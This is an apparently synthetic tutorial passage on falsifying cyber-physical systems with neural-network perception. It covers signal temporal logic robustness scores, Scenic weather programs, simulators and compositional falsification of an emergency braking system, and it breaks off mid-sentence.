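# Falsification of cyber-physical systems with machine-learning perception under environmental conditions

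## The loop of perception, control and vehicle, and how a requirement is scored

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine, such as a car, aircraft or robot, run by software that senses the world and acts on it. In many of these systems, a trained neural network called the perception component now does part of the sensing. It uses a camera image or lidar scan to estimate, for example, the distance to the obstacle ahead. Fog, low sun or unfamiliar scenery can make its estimate wrong, and a wrong estimate may or may not lead to an accident. Falsification is a way to search for the cases where it does. An engineer writes down a requirement, builds a simulation of the machine and its surroundings, and has a search algorithm vary the conditions until the simulated machine breaks the requirement.

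### The loop in one equation

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole arrangement in a single line:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

It is easiest to read from the inside out, with a car driving towards a stationary obstacle as the example. The state x(t) holds the physical facts at time step t, here the car's speed and its true distance from the obstacle. The environment e holds the conditions outside the car, such as the density of the fog. The perception component h needs both, because an obstacle 40 metres away looks different in sunshine and in fog. h includes both the camera and the network that processes its images. Its output is an estimate of the distance, or perhaps only a report that something is there. The controller g turns that output into a command, such as full braking. The dynamics f describe the physics of the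 car, giving its speed and distance one step later from the current speed, distance and brake command. The new state then goes back into h, which is why engineers call this a closed loop.

The controller receives only h(x, e), not x, so when h(x, e) is wrong, the controller chooses an action suited to a situation that does not exist. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the network misses an obstacle, the car does not brake, and at the next step it is closer, still moving fast, and its camera captures a different image. Being closer sometimes helps, because the obstacle fills more of the image, but it can also just leave less room to stop. A test on a fixed set of images cannot show either effect.

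The equation simplifies the world in two ways. The environment e has no time index, so the weather stays the same throughout a run. It also enters only through h, so the equation can represent fog obscuring what the car sees, but not rain making the road slippery. A slippery road changes f, which a later section covers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that finding every factor that influences perception is hard, and they leave it to domain experts to choose the dominant ones to include in e.

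### Why the requirement covers the whole car

The network is the part under suspicion, but a requirement placed on it, such as "whenever there is a car in the image, report a car", is hard to state mathematically because someone has to define the set of images that contain a car, from every angle and in every light. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, find that no exact characterisation of what a pedestrian looks like exists. The difficulty is partly circular, since a procedure that could tell from the pixels alone, without mistakes, whether and where an image shows a pedestrian would already be the perfect detector the engineers were trying to build. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, a software toolkit for this kind of testing, call a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

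*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) proposes specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of giving the network a specification of its own. For example, "the car always keeps a minimum distance from any object" is a statement about positions, which a simulator can report exactly, and it contains no term for the network. Such a requirement also involves the car's surroundings. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that "shall not collide with pedestrians" involves the pedestrians as much as the car, so a tester has to check the two together.

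Another reason is that the network's mistakes do not always cause accidents in simulation, but an error rate would count them all equally. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, simulated an emergency braking system in which radar measures distances up to 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier watches the road beyond that. When the car started at 25 mph, 40 metres from a stationary vehicle, one misclassified picture led to a collision. When it started at 28 mph, 50 metres away, a misclassification did no harm, and the car stayed at least 9.93 metres from the vehicle. A second classifier got a picture wrong at a distance of 4.88 metres, but this had no effect because the system does not use the classifier at such a short range.

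Regulators write requirements in the same form. The US rule for automatic emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires that the car "does not collide with the lead vehicle" in its tests, and it sets no accuracy figure for any detector. In the tests where the lead vehicle is stopped and the driver does not brake, the car approaches at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h. The rule applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029, but the US road safety agency proposed in November 2026 to move the date to 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

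The requirement "never hits the obstacle" is exact but incomplete, because a car that refuses to move satisfies it. The US standard partly addresses this with a separate test for false activation, in which the system must not brake hard for no reason. According to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, "never crash" also needs an "unless" clause, which must itself be stated formally. Their example is another driver who behaves adversarially. If the search can control that driver, it can produce a crash that no controller could have avoided, which teaches us little. Weather poses a milder form of the same problem, since any car that relies on a camera will fail in thick enough fog. The requirement therefore has to state the range of conditions it covers. The US standard does this mostly by exclusion, allowing tests only on dry pavement and ruling out rain, fog, and driving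 straight towards or away from a low sun.

Perception can, however, be specified inside a simulator. The settings determine how many pedestrians are in the scene and where they are, so "detects every pedestrian that the simulator drew" is a well-formed statement. Girard-Satabin and colleagues raised the difficulty of specifying perception in order to get around it, and they set out to prove such statements for every setting. The same statement about photographs of real streets remains out of reach. Perception contracts, discussed near the end, start from the requirement on the whole car and work out which perception errors the car can tolerate while still meeting it.

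### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Requirements on a moving car concern quantities that change over time, and they are commonly written in signal temporal logic (STL). *Video2STL* (2026) credits the language to Maler and Nickovic in 2004. The smallest STL formula is an inequality about the state at one moment, such as "distance minus 5 is at least zero". Larger formulas combine these inequalities using "not", "and" and "or", and the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Each time operator can have a time window [a, b], measured in seconds from the present.

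An STL formula is true or false of a given run. For a search that is not much to go on, since a run in which the car stops 30 metres short and a run in which it stops 10 centimetres short both count as "true". Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, therefore gave such formulas a number in place of a truth value. This is the robustness score. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules:

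| Formula | True when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 0 | the quantity p is at least zero now | the value of p now |
| not A | A is false | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of the two scores |
| always[a,b] A | A is true at every moment in the window | the minimum of A's score over the window |
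| eventually[a,b] A | A is true at some moment in the window | the maximum of A's score over the window |
| A until[a,b] B | B is true at some moment in the window, and A is true up to then | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score so far; the result is the largest of these |

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that the run violates it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a score of exactly zero as inconclusive. The score for "always" is a minimum over time because the condition must hold at every moment, so the worst moment determines the score. The score for "until" is the highest one obtained over all the moments at which B could take over from A.

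Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep its speed at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. One throttle pattern gives a peak of about 119.6 and a score of +0.42. Another gives a peak of about 120.2 and a score of −0.21, which is a violation. In the first case, the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window ends, but this does not affect the score.

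An example from Corso and colleagues uses more of the rules. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. If H and V are the two separations, the score for "too close in both directions" is the smaller of 500 − H and 100 − V. The "not" reverses the sign, which gives the larger of H − 500 and V − 100, and "always" takes the minimum of that over the flight. At H = 450 and V = 130 the score is +30, because the aircraft are too close horizontally but far enough apart vertically. At H = 2,000 and V = 40 it is +1,500, and the vertical gap does not affect it. This illustrates one of the weaknesses that Corso and colleagues list, that quantities with large values can dominate the score. Rescaling the quantities helps if their ranges are known in advance. The other weakness is that minimums and maximums give the score kinks,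 so a search cannot simply follow a slope downhill.

Falsification is the search for a starting state x(0) and an environment e for which the resulting run has a negative score on a given requirement. That run, together with the conditions that produced it, is a counterexample. In practice, the search tries to minimise the score and can stop as soon as it drops below zero. Many kinds of algorithm can do this. A recent one uses a language model, which in tests by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 benchmark requirements.

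Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A counterexample shows that a failure is possible in the model, but that failure may require weather that occurs once in a century. They also note that falsification suits requirements that forbid something, because a finite run can show that a car hit an obstacle but not that it will never reach its destination. With a deadline, a finite run can also show that the car failed to reach its destination, since "reaches the goal within 100 seconds" is violated if the car has not arrived by then.

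### A car braking in fog

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. The requirement is "always, distance > 0", so the score of a run is the car's smallest distance to the obstacle during that run.

Until the network detects the obstacle, h reports a clear road, g commands no braking and f keeps the speed at 20 m/s. From the moment of detection g commands full braking. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a covers v²/(2a) before it stops, which here is 400/16 = 25 metres. The distance shrinks all the way to standstill, so its minimum is whatever remains at the end:

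score = detection distance − v²/(2a)

In clear air the network detects the obstacle at 40 metres, and the score is 40 − 25 = +15. In fog it detects it only at 22 metres, and the score is 22 − 25 = −3. The fog, together with the run it produces, is a counterexample. The speed, brakes and controller are the same in both runs. Only e differs, and it affects the score only through the detection distance. The requirement fails when that distance drops below 25 metres.

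For a real network, there is no known formula for how detection distance depends on fog, so the search has to pick a fog density, simulate the run, read the score and repeat. A numerical score is more useful here than a safe/unsafe verdict. Scores that fall from +15 to +9 to +4 as the fog thickens indicate that thicker fog brings the system closer to a violation, but three verdicts of "safe" would not reveal this trend.

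The example leaves out delay. A real system needs time to process the image and build up brake pressure, and at 20 m/s the vehicle travels 2 metres in every tenth of a second. A delay of three quarters of a second would reduce the +15 to zero. The example also assumes that once the network has detected the obstacle, it keeps detecting it.

The −3 is also a simplification, because a real car would not stop 3 metres beyond the front of an obstacle. The calculation lets the car pass through the obstacle so that worse runs still get lower scores. In this simple model, the overshoot also gives the speed at impact, which is √(2a × overshoot), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h) for 3 metres. This relation fails if the network never detects the obstacle, because the distance then keeps falling for as long as the simulation runs. The collision that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia found starting from 25 mph and 40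 metres had a score of −24.60, which is also possible only in a model where the car keeps going after contact.

The US standard's tests with a stopped vehicle include a speed of 72 km/h but not fog, so a car with this defect could pass.

### Why the search does not run over pixels

The network's input is an image, and there are too many possible images for the search to try them all. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1,800,000 values (three per pixel), each with 256 possible levels. As Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia point out, that makes 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits. One run of the car needs a sequence of these images.

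Nearly all of these images are meaningless, which is a bigger problem than their number, since a clever search need not visit them all. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that every such array of numbers is an image, but that few make sense and nobody can describe which ones do. A search over pixels would therefore spend its time on static that no camera will record. If it found an image that fooled the network, there would be no true distance to compare with the network's answer, because the image doesn't come from a scene. Making small changes to a real photograph, as in the large literature on adversarial examples, avoids the static. But a search that stays close to the original photograph will miss the effects of fog or a setting sun, which change nearly every pixel by a lot.

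In simulation, the search picks values for a few settings, such as the fog density and the position of the obstacle, and the simulator draws the image from them. The distance to the obstacle is therefore known for every image, and the loop can continue from that scene. The set of all combinations of these values is the abstract feature space. Choosing which settings to vary is the first practical step in setting up a search.

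## Describing weather, light and scene with a few parameters

To search over settings instead of pixels, an engineer needs a fixed rule that turns each combination of settings into a picture. Dreossi and colleagues define such a rule in their emergency braking study for a small family of pictures, all showing one car on the same two-lane desert highway. The pictures differ only in how far left or right the car is, how far away it is, and how bright the image is. Each of these is expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so every picture has its own point in a cube, called the abstract feature space.

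An abstraction function α maps a picture to a point, and a concretization function γ maps the point back to the picture. The three coordinates give the car's horizontal position, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture. For example, γ(0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with the car on the left and close to the camera, and γ(1, 1, 1) is a bright picture with the car on the right and far away. Inception-v3, one of the image classifiers in the study, fails to recognise the car at about (0.19, 0.02, 0.46), where the car is well to the left and very close, in medium light.

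The definition requires α to map different pictures to different points. This is possible only because the pictures in the family differ in nothing except the parameters. If the colour of the car also varied, two pictures that differed only in that colour would map to the same point. Computing α for a photograph of a real road would require solving the same problem as the perception component. The search never needs α, however, because it starts from a point and applies γ.

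In the loop equation from the previous section, x is the state of the car and e is the environment. The cube includes parameters from both. Brightness is part of e and stays constant during a run. Distance is part of x, so the search sets only its initial value, and the car's braking determines it after that. The vehicle model works in metres, so someone also has to decide what distances 0 and 1 represent.

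### Writing scenes in Scenic

In the cube, any value of one parameter can go with any value of the others, but most scenes don't allow every combination. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) give the example of placing 12 cars at random, which produces cars that face sideways or overlap. They designed the programming language Scenic to avoid this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run produces one scene for a simulator to render.

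Scenic has a few built-in distributions for random values. `Range(20, 40)` gives any number between 20 and 40 with equal chance, `Uniform` picks from a list with equal chance, `Discrete` picks from a list with weights, and `Normal` draws from a bell curve. If the programmer creates a car without further details, Scenic puts it at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The object named `ego` is the vehicle whose camera supplies the images. The keyword `param` sets conditions for the whole scene, such as the time of day. Scenic passes these on without interpreting them, so an interface to the simulator has to translate them.

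Constraints follow the keyword `require`. By default, objects also must not overlap, must lie inside the workspace, and must be visible from the ego vehicle. Early versions treated the world as essentially flat. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* describes the version that added three-dimensional geometry.

Scenic's *Scene Generation* sets out how the software produces a scene:

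1. It decides which of the soft requirements (explained below) to enforce this time.
2. It asks an external sampler, if there is one, for the values that a search algorithm controls.
3. It draws all the other random values.
4. It checks the requirements. If the scene breaks one, it throws the scene away and goes back to step 2.

A soft requirement such as `require[0.9]` applies in 90% of scenes, so its condition holds in at least 90% of them. If the condition would hold in half of all scenes anyway, it also holds in half of the remaining 10%, which brings the total to 95%.

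Discarding scenes that break the requirements is simple and gives exactly the distribution that the programmer described, but it can be slow. If no scene can meet the requirements, sampling never ends unless the number of attempts is limited. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Scenic also rules out some impossible positions in advance, such as those too near the edge of the road for a car to fit, which could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more.

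Step 2 connects Scenic to falsification. An ordinary Scenic program has a fixed distribution, whereas a search changes its choices as the scores come in. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) therefore added external parameters. `VerifaiRange(5, 15)` covers the same interval as `Range(5, 15)`, but a sampler from the VERIFAI toolkit picks the value. According to the Scenic documentation, the default sampler spreads its picks evenly, and one extra line switches to a sampler that moves towards low scores. This kind of sampler needs a score for every proposal, but a rejected scene is never simulated and has no score, so Scenic returns a special value instead.

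Here is a short program for the braking car. It leaves out the lines that load the road map and the simulator.

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'    # a sampler that learns from scores

clouds = VerifaiRange(0, 100)      # per cent of the sky covered
share  = Range(0, 1)               # how much of the possible rain falls

param hour = VerifaiRange(6, 18)
param cloudiness = clouds
param rain = max(0, clouds - 60) * 2.5 * share

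ego = new Car
obstacle = new Car ahead of ego by VerifaiRange(20, 60)
require (distance to intersection) > 100
```

The search controls the cloud cover, the hour and the distance to the obstacle, and Scenic chooses the rest at random. When cloud cover is 60% or less, `max(0, clouds - 60)` is zero and the scene is dry. At 80% cloud cover the rain can reach 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and at 100% it can reach 100. The program uses arithmetic instead of "if it is cloudy, it may rain" because Scenic does not allow an `if` that depends on a random value, except in the scripts that control moving objects. On a bend, a point 60 metres straight ahead may be off the road, in which case Scenic rejects the scene.

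Suppose instead that the program drew cloud cover and rain independently, each uniformly from 0 to 100. In 60% of the scenes, rain would fall from a sky that the program above treats as too clear for it. An engineer learns little from a failure in such a scene, and a search for low scores may favor these scenes, since a network trained on real weather has processed few images like them. Adding `require rain == 0 or clouds > 60` would remove them, but it would also make all the remaining tests wet. A number drawn from a continuous range is practically never exactly zero, so Scenic would reject every scene with a clear sky. The taxiing study avoids this by deciding first whether it rains. Two thirds of its scenes are dry, with any type of cloud, and the others combine rain with only those cloud types that can produce it.

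A drawback of the program is that it excludes sunshowers. It also has no setting for a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped, even though low sun on a wet road might confuse a camera.

### Producing the sensor data

The easiest way to build γ is to edit pictures. Dreossi and colleagues' cube does this by varying a car's position on a fixed background of road and desert and adjusting the brightness. Anything an engineer can paste in or apply as a filter can become a parameter. But each edit leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so darkening a picture does not lengthen the shadows as a setting sun would. In a closed loop, the picture can respond to the controlled car's motion only along the axes of the cube, so as the car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle grows while the road surface and the desert stay still. A network that processes one image at a time might cope with that,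 but one that compares successive frames would receive contradictory evidence about whether the car is moving.

A driving or flight simulator keeps a three-dimensional model of the scene and renders it from the vehicle's current position, so each control command affects the next image. It also computes some effects of the chosen parameters, such as where shadows fall at a given time of day. Testers can vary only the parameters that the simulator exposes. To test a car detector, Fremont, Kim and colleagues used the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where they could set the time of day, one of 14 types of weather, and the model and colour of each car, but could not change the shapes of the car models.

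Simulator settings do not always do what their names suggest. In the taxiing study, the flight simulator X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the team searched only from 25% upwards. According to the *Python API reference* for version 0.9.11 of the driving simulator CARLA, its weather settings act independently of one another. More rain does not produce puddles or a wetter road, so users who want realistic weather have to script the connections themselves. Puddles always appear in the same places. The weather settings affect only the colour camera, not the other sensors or the physics, so a fog test in that version would not show how fog affects a car that relies on lidar.

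Learned renderers start from recordings of the real world. For example, 3D Gaussian splatting represents a place as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and it can draw that place from new viewpoints in real time. *REAP (2026)*, on automated parking, prefers it to CARLA because CARLA's hand-modelled objects look noticeably different from real ones. The rendered view follows the vehicle's motion, but *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the new views were never photographed. A plain reconstruction also keeps the light and weather from the day it was recorded.

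Waymo describes a generative model that produces camera and lidar data for scenes that nobody recorded. Engineers can control the vehicle's driving and the layout of the road and other traffic, and they can set the time of day and the weather through written prompts. Waymo says the images stay realistic on entirely new routes. The prompts are a drawback for falsification because a search cannot adjust them gradually. It can try all 30 combinations of the six times of day and five kinds of weather in Waymo's examples, but it cannot make "foggy" slightly foggier and check whether the score falls, as it can with a fog density. The ground truth is also less certain. A conventional simulator draws a pedestrian from stored coordinates, whereas with a generative model someone has to check that the pedestrian in the image is at the position specified in the layout.

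| Method | What it can vary | Does the image respond to the vehicle's motion? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or compositing pictures | Whatever can be pasted in or filtered: position and size of an object, brightness | Only along the chosen parameters; the background stays still |
| Driving or flight simulator | Whatever the simulator exposes: time, weather, objects and their positions | Yes, from any position in the modelled world |
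| Reconstruction from recordings | Viewpoint and, with additions, objects; light and weather stay as recorded | Yes, near the recorded route |
| Generative model | Almost anything that a prompt or layout can describe, often in words and not numbers | Yes, including on new routes, according to Waymo |

### A whole environment as the test input

Many falsification tools were developed for systems with simpler inputs. The tester describes an input signal, such as the position of the car in front over time, as a curve with a few adjustable numbers and feeds it to the system. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, argue that this is the wrong model for a vehicle that steers by its own sensors. A search can choose the position of a leading car, the direction of the wind or a patient's blood glucose in advance because these can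 vary freely. In a closed loop, however, each camera image depends on how the car steered in response to the earlier ones, so a stream chosen in advance would soon show a road that the car is no longer on.

Elimelech and colleagues therefore use the environment and the vehicle's starting state as the input. The simulator generates the sensor data step by step, along with the vehicle's path. Their equations have the same form as the loop equation, except that the environment also enters the dynamics f, so the same description can cover both fog and a slippery road. The environment is fixed before the run starts, but it can include a schedule, such as rain that begins after ten seconds.

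Elimelech and colleagues divide the contents of an environment into parameters and elements. Parameters are required and affect the whole scene. In their example, a small car uses lidar to drive along a track, and the parameters are the track's curve, length and width. Elements are optional and local, such as the circular obstacles in this example, each described by two coordinates and a radius. Two obstacles take six numbers and five take fifteen, so the number of variables isn't fixed, but many search methods need a fixed list of continuous ranges. Elimelech and colleagues therefore recast falsification as a planning problem, which they call meta-planning, so that existing planning algorithms can search by adding and removing obstacles.

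The division also saves computing time. If the search moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the run stays the same until the lidar first detects the change, so the simulator can resume from that moment. A change in fog density would normally affect the images from the start, so the simulator would have to repeat the whole run.

The argument is convincing for cameras and lidar, but with signal inputs a tester can feed in wrong distances directly, without a renderer, and quickly find out which errors would be dangerous. Such a test cannot show whether any weather or scenery would ever cause those errors.

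### Choosing the parameters and leaving some out

In practice, engineers choose the parameters from those their simulator offers. They have reason to choose few, because each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give a thousand combinations, six give a million and ten give ten billion. A good search doesn't test every combination, but it still has a larger space to cover when there are more parameters.

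Leaving a parameter out fixes that condition at one value, usually the simulator's default. If no parameter controls the colour of the obstacle, every run may contain a white car, and a network that overlooks dark cars at dusk will pass. A default chosen at random can also leave conditions untested. According to CARLA's *Scenic* guide, a program that does not specify the weather gets one of CARLA's presets at random, but the 14 presets in version 0.9.11 run from "ClearNoon" to "HardRainSunset" and include none for night or fog.

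The taxiing study searched over six parameters for position, heading, clouds, rain and time of day. The search originally had more parameters, which placed a tyre mark on the runway. The team reasonably removed them after experiments showed that the mark had a negligible effect on the aircraft, although a retrained network might react differently. The search also had no parameter for shadows, yet it happened to lead the team to a failure caused by the aircraft's own shadow, because X-Plane drew the shadow from the time of day and the clouds. If the team had instead used edited pictures with a brightness control, they would have missed this failure.

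Engineers also choose how often each value comes up. These probabilities affect how soon a random search finds a counterexample and any failure rate the team reports, but whether a counterexample exists depends only on which scenes are possible. The rain in one third of the taxiing runs was a modelling decision, so it doesn't show how often it rains at an airport. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did base one default on data, giving cars colours in the same proportions as on real roads. That is sensible for testing average accuracy, but a search for failures might do better to give rare colours more weight.

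### Design domains and triggering conditions

For a road vehicle, part of the choice follows from the operational design domain, the set of conditions that the manufacturer designed the system for. It might include daylight and light rain but exclude snow. Fremont and colleagues suggest writing this domain as one very general Scenic program and searching it for violations. In the program above, the range from 6 to 18 hours would then limit the domain to daytime, at least at a latitude and season where those hours are light. A counterexample inside the domain reveals a defect in the system. One outside it shows where the domain has to end, and is still useful if the vehicle might encounter those conditions.

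Translating a design domain into simulator settings takes judgement because the two use different scales. A manufacturer might limit a system to a certain number of millimetres of rain per hour, but CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 for none to 100 for heavy rain, with no physical unit. Testers have to decide which setting corresponds to the limit, and choosing one that is too low can make the system look better by leaving out the heaviest rain it is meant to handle.

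The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 approaches the same problem by starting from hazards. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers hazardous behaviour that results from the limits of a system's performance or from its intended function. Faults such as a broken component fall under ISO 26262 instead. A neural network that misses a car in a foggy camera image therefore falls under ISO 21448, since nothing has broken. The standard's term for what sets off such behaviour is "triggering condition". FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving that refers to the standard, defines the term as specific conditions in a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction "possibly leading to a hazardous event". Its example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway.

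A counterexample specifies a value for every parameter of the scene, but perhaps only one or two of those values matter. If the simulated car fails at 16:40 with 12% cloud, 31 metres from a grey car, the triggering condition may be just the low sun. Further tests are needed to identify it. A triggering condition only has to be able to lead to a hazard, whereas a counterexample includes a run in which the vehicle broke its requirement.

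ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that the main goal of ISO 21448 is to reduce the remaining risk to a reasonable minimum. This requires evidence that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Falsification can find unknown unsafe scenarios only among combinations of the conditions that engineers chose to include. It can discover that thin cloud, a low sun and a grey car together cause a collision, even if nobody had thought of that combination, but it will miss a collision caused by wet leaves on the road if nobody included leaves. Engineers therefore need another way to decide which conditions to include. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, finds that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering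 conditions. The thesis proposes a structured vocabulary that links scenarios to weaknesses in a system's functions and to the dangerous manoeuvres that may result.

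## Splitting the search between the vehicle model and the perception network

Even a search over a few parameters requires rendering many images. A ten-second run at ten camera frames per second needs a hundred, and the network must process each one before the simulation can continue. Many of these runs reveal nothing about the network, because a car that starts at low speed far from an obstacle stops in time whatever the network detects, and a car that starts at high speed close to one crashes even with perfect detection. Dreossi and colleagues designed compositional falsification, the method used in their emergency braking study, to concentrate on the cases in between. They presented it in 2017 and published a longer version with a second study in 2019. The method first simulates the vehicle without images, then tests the network on single images without the vehicle, and finally runs the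 two together.

### The region of uncertainty

To simulate the vehicle without images, the method swaps the network for a simple stand-in. Perfect perception is easy to imitate, because the simulator knows whether there is an obstacle ahead and can pass this on to the controller. Always-wrong perception is just as easy, and reports a clear road whenever there is an obstacle. Let U⁺ be the set of starting conditions from which the car meets its requirement with perfect perception, and U⁻ the set from which it does so with always-wrong perception. The region of uncertainty is what remains of U⁺ after removing U⁻:

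U_rou = U⁺ \ U⁻

The braking car from the first section needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v. Suppose it starts 50 metres from a stationary obstacle and also has a radar that detects every obstacle within 30 metres. With perfect perception it starts braking at 50 metres, and with perception that is always wrong it starts at 30, when the radar detects the obstacle.

| Starting speed | Stopping distance | Score, perfect perception | Score, always-wrong perception |
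|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 25 m | +25 | +5 |
| 24 m/s | 36 m | +14 | −6 |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | −6.25 | −26.25 |

Of the three starting speeds, only 24 m/s is in the region of uncertainty, because the outcome there depends on the camera. At 20 m/s the radar is enough without the camera, and at 30 m/s the system fails whatever the camera detects.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate the system with perfect perception from many starting conditions to map out U⁺.
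2. Do the same with always-wrong perception to map out U⁻.
3. Subtract U⁻ from U⁺.
4. Generate pictures that belong to the remaining region, run the network on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
5. Run the complete system, with the real network, from the starting conditions that match those pictures, and look for a negative score.

If step 5 finds no violation, the procedure updates the region and repeats from step 4 until it finds a violation or the computing budget runs out. Step 5 also protects against false alarms, since a wrong output from the network counts as a counterexample only if the simulated car violates its requirement.

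The algorithm also reports every starting condition that fails with perfect perception, without running the real network from there. Strictly, these are counterexamples for the stand-in, but an engineer will still want to know about them because a controller that crashes with perfect information needs repair whatever network it works with.

Step 2 is optional. Without it, the whole of U⁺ serves as the region of uncertainty, which leaves more pictures to search.

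### Searching the pictures

The pictures in step 4 come from the brightness cube. Each picture takes one pass through the network, so a thousand pictures need about as much rendering as ten of the ten-second runs above.

A thousand random points would leave clumps and gaps. Dreossi and colleagues therefore use low-discrepancy sequences, which spread points more evenly. The discrepancy of a set of m points is the largest mismatch, over all boxes B in the cube, between the share of points in the box and the volume of the box:

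D = max over B of | (points in B)/m − volume of B |

If the discrepancy is low, a box that fills a tenth of the cube contains close to a tenth of the points, wherever the box is.

The Halton sequence achieves this with a trick on the digits of the counting numbers. To get the i-th value in base 2, write i in binary, reverse the digits and put them after the point. For i = 6, binary 110 becomes 0.011, which is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. Each further dimension uses another prime number as its base. With bases 2, 3 and 5 for the three axes of the cube, the first six points are:

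| i | Sideways position (base 2) | Distance (base 3) | Brightness (base 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.111 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.444 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.778 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.222 | 0.24 |

In the first column, each new value falls into one of the widest gaps left by the earlier ones. A tester can stop at any time with fairly even coverage, or continue and fill in smaller gaps.

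A lattice sequence uses irrational numbers instead. Its i-th point is (i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂}), where m is the planned number of points, α₁ and α₂ are irrational, and {x} is the part of x after the decimal point. With m = 1,000, α₁ = √2 and α₂ = √3, the first point is (0.001, 0.414, 0.732) and the second is (0.002, 0.828, 0.464). Because the first coordinate rises steadily from 0 to 1, a tester who stops halfway has covered only half of that axis. Neither sequence depends on the results so far, unlike the feedback-driven samplers in the next section.

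The method uses the network's outputs at these points to build a simpler classifier that works directly on the cube. It gives each sampled point the value 1 if the network detected the car and 0 if it didn't, and interpolates linearly in between. Evaluating this approximation requires no rendering, and plotting it shows where the misses cluster.

The algorithm tests the approximation by running the real network on a fresh set of points and counting how often the two disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a chosen threshold ε, the algorithm adds more samples and interpolates again. Dreossi and colleagues cannot guarantee that this loop ends, but they report that it always has in practice.

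They tried this on two image classifiers, AlexNet from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015, with 1,000 lattice points for the approximation and 300 random pictures for the test. The approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 26 of the 300 pictures, an error of 0.0867, and with Inception-v3 on 52, an error of 0.1733. These figures measure how well the approximation imitates each network, not the network's own error rate. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more of the pictures than AlexNet did, even though its approximation had the higher error. This is early work on networks trained on ImageNet, a general photo collection, so the numbers are no guide to a current driving system.

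The stopping test can miss small pockets of error because it averages over the whole cube. Suppose a network misses the car only in a pocket that fills 1% of the cube. An approximation with "detected" everywhere would disagree with the network on about 1% of the test pictures, and would pass with any ε above that. If the pocket fills only a thousandth of the cube, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 test pictures falls inside it. A thousand evenly spread samples would land there about once. For Inception-v3, the lattice found one such miss, surrounded by correct answers, at the point with the very close car described in the previous section.

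### Emergency braking: which misses matter

The braking study models the vehicle in Simulink, a standard tool for simulating control systems. The vehicle starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, and must keep the distance between them above zero. Its controller switches between four modes (safe, warning, braking and collision mitigation) according to the time left before a collision. Radar takes over from the camera at 30 metres, so the region of uncertainty lies entirely above that distance.

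Matching starting distances with pictures requires a scale for the distance axis of the cube. Dreossi and colleagues set it by hand, with a starting distance of 40 metres corresponding to 0.2, so the full axis represents 200 metres. The classifier could matter in this study only between 30 and 60 metres, which is 15% of the axis. Since the 1,000 samples covered the whole cube, only about 150 of them showed a car in that range.

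AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane and to miss one in the middle of the road, which Dreossi and colleagues put down to too few training pictures of cars in that position. At a brightness of 0.2, its approximation pointed to misses for sideways positions between 0.4 and 0.5. They combined such pictures with starting conditions from the region of uncertainty and ran the complete system:

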